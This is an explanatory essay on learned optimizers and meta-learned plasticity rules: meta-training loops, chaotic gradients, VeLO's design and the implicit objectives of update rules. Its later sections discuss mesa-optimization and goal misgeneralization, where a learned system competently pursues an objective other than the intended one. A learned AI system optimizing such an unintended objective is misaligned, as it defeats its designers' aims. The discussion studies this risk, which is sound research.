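# The implicit objectives of learned optimizers and meta-learned plasticity rules

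## Update rules that are learned instead of designed

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights in small steps until the network does some task well, and the update rule determines each change. People have written most update rules by hand, but since about 1990 some researchers have trained the rule too. They give the rule its own adjustable parameters, use it to train many networks, and keep the parameters with which those networks perform well.

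Learned update rules belong to two families. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that takes in gradients, which measure how the error of the network being trained responds to each weight, and outputs weight changes. A plasticity rule changes each connection using signals available at that connection, chiefly the activity of the two neurons it joins, much as neuroscientists think synapses change in the brain. In both families, people choose the tasks the rule is trained on and how it is scored, but they don't specify what it should do at each step or directly control what it will improve on other tasks.

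### From one setting to many

Gradient descent is the simplest hand-written rule. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of data, and the gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla \ell(w_t)$$

The symbol $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $\ell$ for the loss, $g_t$ for its gradient and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the one setting a user has to choose. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) plot the weight change an update rule makes against the gradient. Gradient descent is then a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum, which tracks the direction of recent gradients, shifts the line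 up or down. RMSProp, which tracks their size, changes its slope. Adam, a common default in deep learning, does both. People designed all of these rules and left users a few numbers to tune.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) writes the gradient descent step as $U(g;\alpha) = \alpha g$, then replaces that $U$ with a neural network $U(g,\dots;\theta)$, where $\theta$ holds all the parameters of the learned rule. The dots stand for the network's other inputs, such as the current value of the weight, the loss, or running averages of past gradients. The network can be small. The one in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) has a single hidden layer of 32 units and about a thousand parameters, and it outputs a direction and a step size for one weight at a time. Such designs apply the same network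 separately to every weight of the optimizee, the network being trained, so one rule can train optimizees of many sizes.

A plasticity rule can update weights without a gradient. The classic form, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is $\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y$, which strengthens the connection between two neurons in proportion to the product of their activities $x$ and $y$, at a speed set by $\eta$. Another signal can scale the change. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), a local trace records the activity on both sides of each connection, and the reward that the environment returns after the agent acts controls how much the trace changes the weight.

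Such a rule can be made trainable in different ways. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) gives each layer its own local loss and trains the coefficients of that loss. The loss is a weighted sum of simple products of nearby quantities: the layer's inputs, weights and outputs, and those of layers a few steps downstream. *AutoHebb* (2026) instead trains a set of fixed weights in the network, and the network also generates the signal that controls its own plasticity.

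Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, does not always involve learning the update rule. For example, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning learns starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent adapts quickly. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) therefore distinguishes it from methods that learn the rule itself.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

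Meta-training, the training of the rule, uses two nested loops. The outer loop first draws a task, consisting of some data, a loss, and an optimizee with random initial weights. The inner loop then trains the optimizee for $N$ steps. At each step, the rule receives the current gradient and changes the weights, while $\theta$ stays fixed. This produces a trained network and a record of its loss during training. The outer loop condenses that record into one score, estimates which small change to $\theta$ would improve it, and makes that change. Only $\theta$ carries over to the next round. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) run 100,000 of these outer steps on tiny image-classification tasks.

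In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t\,\ell_\tau(w_t)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad w_{t+1}=w_t-U\big(\nabla \ell_\tau(w_t),\dots;\theta\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $\mathcal D$ is the meta-training distribution from which the outer loop draws tasks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The inner loss $\ell_\tau$ is the loss of the task on which the optimizee is training. The meta-objective $L$ is the score the outer loop uses to evaluate the rule, and the horizon $N$ is the length of the inner run. The weights $c_t$ set how much each step of the run counts. If they are all equal, the rule scores well by keeping the average loss over the run low. If only the last is above zero, only the final loss counts. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient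 descent*, chose equal weights, partly because a score that depends only on the last step provides no training signal from the earlier parts of a run. VeLO's meta-objective is the final training loss. Metz and colleagues (2019) also tried scoring the rule on validation data, which is held back from the optimizee's training. The loss inside $L$ and the loss whose gradient the rule receives are then different functions.

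This is a bilevel problem, one optimization inside another. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) write the inner level in the textbook way, as the exact minimizer of the inner loss. This is an idealization, because a real rule takes $N$ steps and then stops, whether or not it has reached a minimum. The second half of the formula above requires only that the rule was run, not that $U$ lowers the inner loss. Any pressure on the rule to lower it comes through $L$.

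Plasticity rules can be learned the same way, with local activity in place of the gradient. For an agent, the score is usually the reward it collects over its episodes. The outer loop can use gradients or an evolutionary algorithm.

The distribution $\mathcal D$ determines which tasks, network sizes and run lengths can affect $\theta$. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues generated tasks by sampling a type of network, a dataset, a loss function, and settings such as depth and width, and then altered some tasks further, for example by changing the numerical precision. They sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones to save computation. *Celo2* (2026) used a much narrower distribution of four image datasets shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Its learned rule still trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for 25 times as many steps as any run in its meta-training. A wide distribution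 is therefore not always necessary for transfer, but the outer loop never scored the rule under similar conditions.

### Why a long inner loop is hard to train through

The obvious way to improve $\theta$ is to treat the whole inner run as one long computation and backpropagate through it, that is, apply the chain rule from the final loss back to every use of the rule. The trouble is that the chain rule multiplies one factor per step. Metz and colleagues work this out for the simplest case, where the only thing to learn is the learning rate $\alpha$ of gradient descent:

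$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\alpha}=\Big\langle g_T,\;-\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\alpha H_j)\Big)g_i\Big\rangle$$

$T$ is the number of steps, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives at step $j$, which describes how sharply the loss surface curves there. If each factor in the product stretches the same direction by 10 per cent, a hundred steps stretch it by a factor of about 14,000, and a thousand steps by about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$.

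These huge derivatives are formally correct, which makes the problem worse. In a toy example from the same work, the loss has two valleys. Gradient descent with low momentum settles in the nearer valley, but slightly more momentum carries it to the deeper one. The final loss, plotted against the momentum setting, has near-vertical cliffs, and the derivative there gives little information about which setting is better overall. Small real networks are similarly sensitive. With all randomness held fixed, 40 steps of Adam produce drastically different weights as the learning rate varies between 0.1469 and 0.1484.

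Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, identify this as chaos, the sensitivity to small changes familiar from weather models, and find it in physics simulators as well as in learned optimizers. However, many random directions through the parameters of their learned optimizer gave smooth curves, and they chose the one they plotted from ten candidates because it showed the instability well.

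One remedy is truncation, which cuts the run into short segments and backpropagates only within each. This keeps the derivatives small but biases them. Metz and colleagues used short segments to tune Adam's learning rate, starting close to the best value. The outer loop lowered the learning rate, which raised the outer loss. The summed short-segment gradients were anti-correlated with the true gradient.

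Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the chain rule altogether. As Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method, one adds random noise to the parameters, runs the whole episode, notes the score, and repeats with many different noise samples. The parameters then move towards the noise that scored well. With noise in mirrored pairs, the estimate for a loss $L$ is

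$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]\approx\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\,\epsilon_i$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is a random Gaussian vector, $\sigma$ the size of the perturbation and $n$ the number of pairs. The left-hand side is the gradient of a blurred version of $L$, averaged over nearby parameter settings, and the blur smooths out the cliffs. It also means that the outer loop favours rules whose near neighbours score well too.

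The evolution strategies (ES) estimate uses only whole-run scores, so no product of factors accumulates over the run. ES needs many inner runs per update, and more as the number of parameters grows, but this is manageable when the rule is small. In the 2019 experiments, the variance of the backpropagated estimate began about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES and ended about twenty orders higher. VeLO's meta-training used ES over full-length runs. Huang and colleagues use a variant, persistent evolution strategies, which works in 50-step segments and keeps the estimate unbiased by adding up the noise from earlier segments.

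### From synaptic rules to VeLO

Learned plasticity rules came first. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1991) proposed treating the rule for changing a synapse as a function with adjustable parameters that takes local inputs and has the same form in many neurons. The group wanted a biologically plausible rule that could still teach networks difficult tasks, and they considered both gradient descent and genetic algorithms for finding it. David Chalmers ran a related experiment with evolved rules in 1990. *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule* (Bengio, Bengio and colleagues, 1997), which later authors often date to 1992, gave a fuller account and added a theoretical analysis of how such rules generalize. The group was concerned with transfer from the start, and titled a short 1993 conference paper *Generalization of a Parametric Learning Rule*.

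Gradient-based rules became popular with Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2016. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, to act as the update rule, using truncated backpropagation on inner runs of 100 steps. On a small network for classifying handwritten digits, the learned rule beat Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers, each with a tuned learning rate. It still beat them when the classifier had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer, but it stopped working when the classifier's smooth sigmoid units were replaced with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

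VeLO was an attempt to overcome such limits through scale. Metz and colleagues used roughly 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, to train it. They reported that, without tuning, it trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half. Rezk and colleagues then ran it on four larger workloads from an independent benchmark and found no consistent advantage over ordinary optimizers at their default settings. The results may differ partly because the 83 tasks resembled VeLO's meta-training tasks more closely than the four workloads did.

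Meta-training now takes much less compute. Huang and colleagues' 2026 rules need less than seven hours of it on one modern GPU, and the best of them beats well-tuned AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, on image and language tasks far larger than those it was meta-trained on. On the largest task, training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the hand-designed optimizer Muon still reached the lowest loss.

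### Three candidates for the rule's aim

The objective of a learned rule could mean three things. Someone who uses the rule will naturally say that it aims to lower the inner loss, since that is what it is used for. The objective could also be the meta-objective, which was used to select the rule. Finally, it could be the rule's implicit objective, meaning whatever quantity its updates systematically improve, although no one specified that quantity as the aim.

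During meta-training these mostly go together, because a rule that left the inner loss high would score badly, but they are not identical. VeLO is scored only on the end of the run, and Metz and colleagues note that it may let the loss level off, or even rise, partway through. The difference is also visible in the equations for the rules of Perin and colleagues. In their three-layer digit classifier, the first layer has no access to the correct labels. The local loss that meta-training found for it instead favours large outputs, restrains the weights, and responds to the second layer's activity. Large outputs were not part of the outer objective, but they helped to achieve it. Training with the discovered rules reduced the classification loss on held-out digit classes to 0.89, compared with 0.97 when the first layer stayed frozen at its random initial weights and 0.77 with ordinary backpropagation.

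We can read that objective directly from the rule's formula because Perin and colleagues chose a form that makes it explicit. A rule that is itself a neural network has no formula that shows an objective. If it optimizes for an objective of its own, it may be what safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that is itself an optimizer and whose objective may differ from the one it was trained under.

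The outer loop compares scores only on tasks from $\mathcal D$. A rule that lowers whatever loss it is given can therefore get the same score as one that improves some other quantity that accompanied low loss on those tasks. On an unfamiliar task, the second rule might keep improving that quantity and produce the wrong result, while a rule that has broken down would not consistently improve anything. These two failures can look much the same from the inner loss alone.

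## What it means for an update rule to have an objective

A rule's implicit objective could be a quantity that improved in the runs we happened to observe, or one that would also keep improving if we changed the task, the starting weights or the signals. With the inner loss and the meta-objective, this makes four readings of "the rule's objective":

- the inner loss whose gradient the rule receives;
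- the meta-objective by which the outer loop selected the rule;
- a function that the rule's updates descend;
- whatever the rule goes on bringing about when conditions change.

### A rule with one weight

Take an optizimee with a single weight $w$ and the inner loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$. The gradient is $w-3$, and the best value is $w=3$. Suppose meta-training has produced this rule:

$$\Delta w=-0.1\,\big[(w-3)+0.5\,w\big]=-0.15\,(w-2)$$

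The first term in the brackets is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The second pulls the weight towards zero, whatever the task. The two cancel at $w=2$. Each step removes 15 per cent of the remaining distance, so the weight converges to that point from any starting value.

Someone who starts the run at $w=0$ sees the inner loss fall from 4.5 to 0.5, and could reasonably conclude that the rule minimizes it. But if the run starts at $w=3$, the rule moves the weight away from the optimum and the loss rises from 0 to 0.5. The inner loss steers this rule without being what it minimizes. What the updates do descend is

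$$J(w)=\tfrac12(w-3)^2+\tfrac14w^2$$

whose slope, $1.5w-3$, is exactly the bracket in the rule. Engineers often add a penalty like $\tfrac14w^2$ on purpose and call it weight decay. Here nobody added it.

The meta-objective can explain how the extra pull towards zero arose. Suppose that every meta-training task has its optimum at 0, and that each run starts at $w=1$, lasts ten steps and is scored only on its final loss. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 then finishes with a loss of 0.061, and the rule with the extra pull finishes with 0.019. The outer loop would therefore select the rule with the pull, and its tasks would not reveal the error that the pull causes when the optimum is not at 0. If the optimum is at $a$, the rule settles at $\tfrac23a$ and leaves a loss of $a^2/18$, which is about 0.0006 for $a=0.1$ and 0.5 for $a=3$. At least one real learned optimizer shows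 a similar pull towards zero.

However, the meta-objective only explains the rule's origin. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the updates depend on the inner loss but not on the meta-objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes the same distinction between a system's "purpose", which is what a training process optimized it to do, and its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything.

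To apply the fourth reading, we have to intervene. If we move the optimum to 6, the weight settles at 4. If we knock the weight off course, it returns. If we replace the gradient with zero, the weight shrinks towards zero by 5 per cent per step. These tests can distinguish rules that make the same updates on the original task. For example, a rule that always drove the weight to 2, regardless of the loss, would still drive it to 2 after we moved the optimum.

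More charitably, the rule can also be described as aiming at the true optimum but making an assumption about where optima lie that is wrong for this task. Suppose the gradient points to a noisy estimate of the true optimum, with normally distributed errors of variance 1, and the rule assumes that true optima are normally distributed around zero with variance 2. The best guess after an estimate of 3 is then exactly 2. More accurate gradients would help distinthe two descriptions, because a rule that was estimating the optimum should then weaken its pull, but the formula above keeps the pull constant.

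### Why almost any rule that settles counts as gradient descent

With one weight, we can always find a function whose slope matches the updates, by integrating them. With two weights there may be no such function. Consider the inner loss $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$, which is lowest at the origin, and the rule

$$\Delta u=-\eta\,(u+2v),\qquad \Delta v=-\eta\,(v-2u)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step brings the weights about 8 per cent closer to the optimum and turns them about 12.5 degrees around it, so they spiral in. If this were gradient descent on some function $f$, the partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to $u$ and $v$ would be $u+2v$ and $v-2u$. Differentiating the first with respect to $v$ gives 2, and differentiating the second with respect to $u$ gives −2. These must be equal for any smooth function, so no such $f$ exists.

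The inner loss still falls at every step, and that is enough to rewrite the rule as a more general kind of gradient descent. The direction of steepest descent depends on how we measure distance. If a step north counts as longer than an equal step east, the steepest direction tilts towards the east. A metric defines distance near each point using a symmetric positive definite matrix $M$, which can vary from point to point. Steepest descent under the metric, known as natural gradient descent, moves along $-M^{-1}\nabla\ell$.

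Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved the general result in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. A strict Lyapunov function is a quantity that decreases whenever a continuously changing system is not at rest. For any system with such a function, there is a metric under which the motion is exactly gradient descent on that function wherever the system is moving.

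Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, apply the idea to learning rules, and their proof is short. Let $d$ be the direction of the update and $p=-\nabla\ell$ the direction of steepest descent in the ordinary sense. For small steps, the loss falls if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, that is, if $p^\top d>0$. Now define

$$M=\frac{p\,p^\top}{p^\top d}+\sum_{i=1}^{D-1}q_i\,q_i^\top$$

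where $D$ is the number of weights and the vectors $q_i$ span all the directions perpendicular to $d$. Multiplying $M$ by $d$ gives $p$, because the first term returns $p$ and every other term vanishes. Therefore $d=-M^{-1}\nabla\ell$, as required. $M$ is positive definite because only multiples of $d$ are perpendicular to every $q_i$, and $d$ is not perpendicular to $p$.

For the spiral, we can write $M$ in terms of the outward direction and the sideways direction at each point:

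$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1+4c & 2c\\ 2c & c\end{pmatrix}$$

Any positive $c$ works, so there are infinitely many metrics. The loss isn't unique either. The quantity $\tfrac12(u^2+2v^2)$ also falls throughout the spiral when the steps are small, so we could equally call the rule natural gradient descent on that. The two losses rank the points $(1.2,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$ in opposite orders, though both are lowest at the origin. We can therefore learn from the path where the rule ends up, but not how to rank all the other points.

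In this case, the metric's axes also turn with the weights, so the metric doesn't approach a single value at the origin. Bárta shows in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that this is unavoidable when paths spiral into a resting point, because no choice of metric and twice-differentiable loss gives a gradient description that includes the point itself.

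Saying that a rule "descends some function" adds little to the theorem's assumption that some quantity falls. *Strict Lyapunov functions and energy decay in Hamiltonian chains with degenerate damping* (2024) restates a classical converse result that every asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning a resting point to which the system returns after small disturbances, has a strict Lyapunov function. So any rule that reliably settles is doing natural gradient descent on some function near the point where it settles. Even a rule that fails to settle can qualify. For example, a rule that makes a weight 10 per cent larger at every step descends $-\tfrac12w^2$. The theorem does exclude a rule that cycles forever through the same weights, since no quantity can fall all the way round a loop.

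The claim becomes informative when we name the quantity before looking, or when we restrict the metric. Shoji and colleagues' journal version, *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), notes that Adam and several other hand-designed optimizers correspond to steepest descent under one fixed way of measuring length. The general theorem lets the metric change at every point and every moment. The same work gives a way to see how much distortion a rule requires. If $\psi$ is the angle between the update and steepest descent, the mildest possible metric stretches some directions more than others by a ratio of

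$$\kappa=\frac{1+|\sin\psi|}{1-|\sin\psi|}$$

This is 1 for plain gradient descent and about 18 for the spiral.

Real update rules often have memory, such as momentum, so the loss can rise for a while as the weights overshoot a minimum. Shoji and colleagues handle this by treating the memory as part of the system's state and requiring only that the loss be lower after some window of time. The loss averaged over that window then falls steadily. They tested this on feedback alignment, a rule that replaces the backward pass of backpropagation with fixed random connections. When they trained a small digit classifier with it, they used the test loss averaged over 300 steps. This is a sensible quantity, but the researchers chose it, and nothing in the rule specifies it.

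Large steps are the other complication. In Shoji and colleagues' counterexample, the loss is $-w+2\sin w$, and the rule starts with the weight at zero and adds $2\pi$ at each step. Every step lowers the loss by $2\pi$, even though the loss slopes upwards in the direction of travel at the point where each step begins. The exact rewriting fails here, but a version that uses the change in loss across the whole step still works. A learned optimizer could also lower the loss by jumping across bumps in this way.

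### Oja's rule: an objective without a loss

For some plasticity rules we can derive a meaningful objective even though the rule receives no loss. The standard example is the rule Erkki Oja published in 1982. A neuron receives a vector of zero-mean inputs $x$ and produces the output $y=w^\top x$. The plain Hebbian update is $\Delta w=\eta\,y\,x$. Averaged over many inputs, it becomes $\eta\,Cw$, where $C=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This is $\eta$ times the gradient of $\tfrac12w^\top Cw$, which is half the variance of the output. Hebbian learning therefore increases the output's variance without limit, because lengthening $w$ always increases it.

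Now suppose the weight vector has length one, and we rescale it to length one after every step. Before rescaling, its length is approximately $1+\eta y^2$. Dividing by that, and dropping terms in $\eta^2$, gives Oja's rule:

$$\Delta w=\eta\,(y\,x-y^2\,w)$$

The added term weakens each connection in proportion to its own weight and the square of the neuron's output, so the rule still uses only local signals. To see what it achieves, write $V=w^\top Cw$ for the output variance. With small steps and a weight vector of length one, the average update changes the variance at the rate

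$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2\big(\lVert Cw\rVert^2-V^2\big)\;\ge\;0$$

The rate can't be negative, because $V$ is the dot product of $w$ and $Cw$ and so can't exceed the length of $Cw$. It is zero only when $Cw$ points along $w$, which makes $w$ an eigenvector of $C$. These resting points are unstable unless they have the greatest variance, because a small nudge towards a direction of higher variance grows. The rule therefore finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, called the first principal component. For example, with two uncorrelated inputs of variance 4 and 1, the weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ give an output variance of 2.08, and the rule raises it to 4 by moving all the weight onto the first input.

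This objective also passes the fourth test. If we change the inputs, the rule finds their new direction of greatest variance, even if that direction is useless. For example, if we add a third input that carries only noise, with variance 9, the weights turn towards the noise. Suppose an outer loop had selected Oja's rule because the most variable input in every meta-training task happened to be the informative one. On the noisy task, the rule would find the direction of greatest variance just as effectively as before, but this would ruin the result. Evolved Hebbian rules in agents raise the same problem, and for most of them nobody has a derivation like this one.

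### Is a learned update rule a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs, policies or plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but this behaviour doesn't make it an optimizer, because it runs no search. The optimizer in that case is the person who designed the cap. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion that guides a mesa-optimizer's search its mesa-objective. They also define a behavioural objective, which is the one an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. A behavioural objective is close to an implicit objective, though they concede that even a brick has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense.

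*Risks from Learned Optimization* does not count learned optimizers as mesa-optimizers. It cites the work of Andrychowicz and colleagues as an example of meta-optimization, in which the learned system's task is itself optimization, and reserves "mesa-optimization" for optimization that appears because it happens to help with some other task. This distinction depends on why the optimization arose, but a learned optimizer can still have an objective that differs from the one used to select it. Many people therefore use "mesa-optimizer" more broadly, for any learned system that is itself an optimizer. Whether an update rule fits the broader use depends on three premises, besides the one that a training process produced it.

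One premise is that the rule searches. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights for better ones, and a learned rule does the same job. But the search must happen inside the rule. The candidate weights belong to the optimizee, and the gradient comes from a separate calculation. The rule's own network turns a few numbers about one weight into a step without comparing alternatives. The rule, the optimizee and the gradient calculation together perform a search, but it's much harder to find one inside the rule alone.

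Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* suggests that Hubinger and colleagues' definition is too narrow here. Demski observes that it covers selection but not control, and so excludes systems much more powerful than bottle caps. A selection process can examine many candidates before picking one. A control process, such as a thermostat, steers a single course of events and must deal with the effects of each action. The outer loop of meta-training is clearly selection, particularly when evolution strategies score many perturbed copies of a rule. The inner loop looks more like control, because the rule has access only to the current weights and each step determines where the next begins. But it resembles selection in that the poor networks produced along the way usually do no harm and people use only the last one. That resemblance disappears for a plasticity rule in an agent that must act while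 it learns, because mistakes during learning reduce the reward.

The definition also requires an explicit objective. A learned optimizer usually comes with one, the inner loss, but a person wrote that loss and the rule receives only its gradient. Some participants in the debate ask whether we can retarget a system, meaning that it would pursue a new objective if we replaced the old one. Without this test, they argue, we could describe any program as optimizing whatever it produces. The one-weight rule partly passes, because changing the inner loss redirects its first term but not its pull towards zero, which is built into the rule's parameters. Oja's rule fails because it has no input through which we could give it another objective. The local losses that Perin and colleagues discovered are explicit, but meta-training fixed their coefficients. The test has no sharp boundary, since changing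 enough of a rule's parameters would also redirect it, and at some point we would call the result a different rule.

The remaining premise is that the rule's objective can differ from the one used to select it. The one-weight example shows that this is possible without an internal search or an explicit representation. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

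A different objection is that these rules are optimizers but that this matters little, because they fit networks to data without predicting how different updates would affect the world. Nothing would therefore lead them to acquire resources or resist being changed. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) makes a similar point about RL², in which a reinforcement learning agent learns a second reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in its activations while its weights stay fixed. The post counts this as learned optimization and argues that it arises under ordinary training conditions, when an agent has memory, a range of tasks, and observations related to its rewards and past actions. But it also says that RL² is not itself the danger, and that the main concern is agents that have learned to search or plan.

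One reply is that a definition of optimization that required planning over the world would exclude gradient descent, which is the clearest optimizer there is. That is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't answer the worry about danger. Conjecture offers a more substantial reply, that planning may develop from learning across tasks. An agent trained on many tasks does best if it approximates

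$$P(a\mid h)=\int P(a\mid\psi,h)\,P(\psi\mid h)\,d\psi$$

Here $a$ is the best action, $h$ is what the agent has seen and done so far, and $\psi$ is the unknown details of the current task. A natural way to approximate the integral is to generate several tasks that fit the history, work out the best action in each, and weigh the results, which is much like planning. Conjecture acknowledges that an agent might instead learn shortcuts that approximate the whole integral at once, and it calls its evidence weak. The argument is weaker still for a small update rule that handles one weight at a time. The constant pull in the one-weight rule is such a shortcut, because it acts like a prior on where optima usually lie without the rule having to generate any tasks.

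Learned update rules are therefore optimizers in a loose sense, and there is little reason to think that current ones plan. Their updates could still improve the wrong quantity, whether or not we call the rules optimizers.

### Telling a broken rule from a misdirected one

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Later the doors are blue, and some other objects in the mazes are red. The agent might still go to the doors, reliably go to the red objects instead, or fail to do anything useful. Going to the red objects is goal misgeneralization, because the agent is still competent outside its training distribution, but at something other than the intended objective. Doing nothing useful is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer makes progress on any coherent objective.

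We can compare the one-weight rule with a capability failure in plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent works well on the loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$. If we make the loss 25 times as steep, so that it is $\tfrac{25}{2}(w-3)^2$, every step overshoots the optimum and leaves the weight 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Starting at $w=2$, the weight is about 58 units from the optimum after ten steps.

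No single quantity explains gradient descent's behaviour across tasks. The theorem about metrics allows us to say that it is now maximizing the loss, but the same rule minimizes the loss whenever the valley is shallow enough. We can confirm this by making every update ten times smaller, after which gradient descent converges on $w=3$. If we do the same to the rule with the pull, on the original loss, it still ends at $w=2$, only more slowly, because the pull changes where the rule converges.

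We can therefore tell the two failures apart by checking whether some other quantity, named in advance, keeps improving on new tasks while the intended one does not. We should write down one formula for all the tasks, run the rule from several starting points, and disturb the weights partway through. If the rule keeps returning to the values the formula predicts, as the one-weight rule returns to two-thirds of the optimum, it has a different objective. If its endpoints scatter or run off to infinity, and no formula chosen beforehand predicts them, it has probably broken down, though we may not have thought of the right quantity. Choosing the formula afterwards would prove nothing, because we can nearly always find some quantity that improved.

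How to judge even a clear result depends on what people intended. The one-weight rule misses the minimum of the training loss, but many users care about the loss on new data, which a pull towards small weights often lowers. If the outer loop scored the rule on validation data, this pull may be what its designers wanted.

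## How a learned optimizer computes its updates

The formula for the one-weight rule is short enough that we can see where the weight settles. VeLO computes its updates with two neural networks, and we can learn very little from reading their parameters. But the architecture determines which signals can affect an update, so we can list those, and researchers have analyzed smaller learned optimizers to see how they use such signals.

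### One step of VeLO

VeLO divides the optimizee into tensors, which are blocks of weights that belong together, such as the weight matrix or the biases of one layer. A large network handles each tensor as a whole, and a tiny network handles each single weight. Metz and colleagues chose this split to save computation. An optimizee has far more weights than tensors, so extra work per tensor adds little to the total, while anything that runs once per weight has to be very small.

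At each step the optimizee processes a batch of data, which produces a loss and a gradient. VeLO uses them to update several running averages. For every weight it keeps three averages of past gradients, with decay factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and an average of squared gradients. It also keeps averages of the training loss over ten timescales. Meta-training does not change the formulas for these averages.

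VeLO then summarizes each tensor in a short list of features:

- the spread of its averaged gradients, and the size and spread of its squared gradients, on a logarithmic scale;
- the recent trend of the training loss, where −1 means falling, 0 means flat and 1 means diverging;
- the fraction of training completed;
- the number of dimensions of the tensor, which separates a list of biases from a weight matrix.

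The fraction of training completed enters as nine numbers of the form

$$\tanh\big(10\,(t/T-s)\big)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the planned length of the run, and $s$ takes nine values between 0.03 and 1.1. Each number is a soft switch that moves from −1 to 1 as the run passes the fraction $s$. Halfway through a run, the switch for $s=0.4$ stands at 0.76 and the switch for $s=0.6$ at −0.76. The user has to choose $T$ before training starts.

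Before these features reach the large network, VeLO mixes information between tensors. If $x_i$ is the list of features for tensor $i$, the mixed version is

$$\tilde x_i=F_0(x_i)+\max_j\;\sigma\big(F_1(\sigma(F_2(x_j)))\big)$$

Each $F$ is a linear map with learned coefficients, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and the maximum is over all tensors, separately for each entry. The second term is the same for every tensor, so a strong signal from one layer, such as a sudden growth in its gradients, can change the updates everywhere else in the optimizee.

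The large network is an LSTM with 512 hidden units. It keeps a separate memory for each tensor but uses the same parameters for all of them. For each tensor, the LSTM outputs a step-size signal $c_{\text{lr}}$ and a list of mixing coefficients. VeLO uses the coefficients to blend a bank of learned weight settings into the weights of the tiny network. A network that generates another network's weights is called a hypernetwork. VeLO can therefore apply different tiny networks to a layer's biases and its weight matrix, and change both during the run.

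The tiny network has two hidden layers of four units each. It takes in the gradient averages for one weight and information about the weight's value, after VeLO has divided each input by its typical size across the tensor. It outputs two numbers, $d$ and $m$. Metz and colleagues write that the step combines both, although the formula they print leaves out $m$:

$$\Delta p = 0.001\; d\; e^{\,0.001\,c_{\text{lr}}}\;\lVert p\rVert$$

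Here $p$ is the tensor and $\lVert p\rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If every gradient in a tensor were half as large, gradient descent would take steps half as long. VeLO's tiny network would receive the same gradient inputs, because they are divided by their typical size, and VeLO's steps would shrink only if the LSTM responded to the smaller gradients. The LSTM can also respond to the loss trend or the progress switches, so VeLO's steps can shrink near the end of a run even when the gradients do not. Because the inputs include the weight's own value, VeLO could also pull weights towards zero, as the one-weight rule does, if meta-training favoured it.

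Metz and colleagues tested the hypernetwork design by meta-training six kinds of optimizer on small classifiers of 8-by-8-pixel images, and the hypernetwork reached the lowest outer loss. VeLO's computation per weight takes about 46 times as long as that of plain gradient descent, but computing the gradient usually takes much longer than either. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add about 2 per cent to the computation needed for training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. According to *Celo2*, VeLO and two later rules, Celo and the paper's own, use roughly the same kind of per-weight network and differ in details such as the progress features and the final formula.

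### The tasks and scores that shaped VeLO

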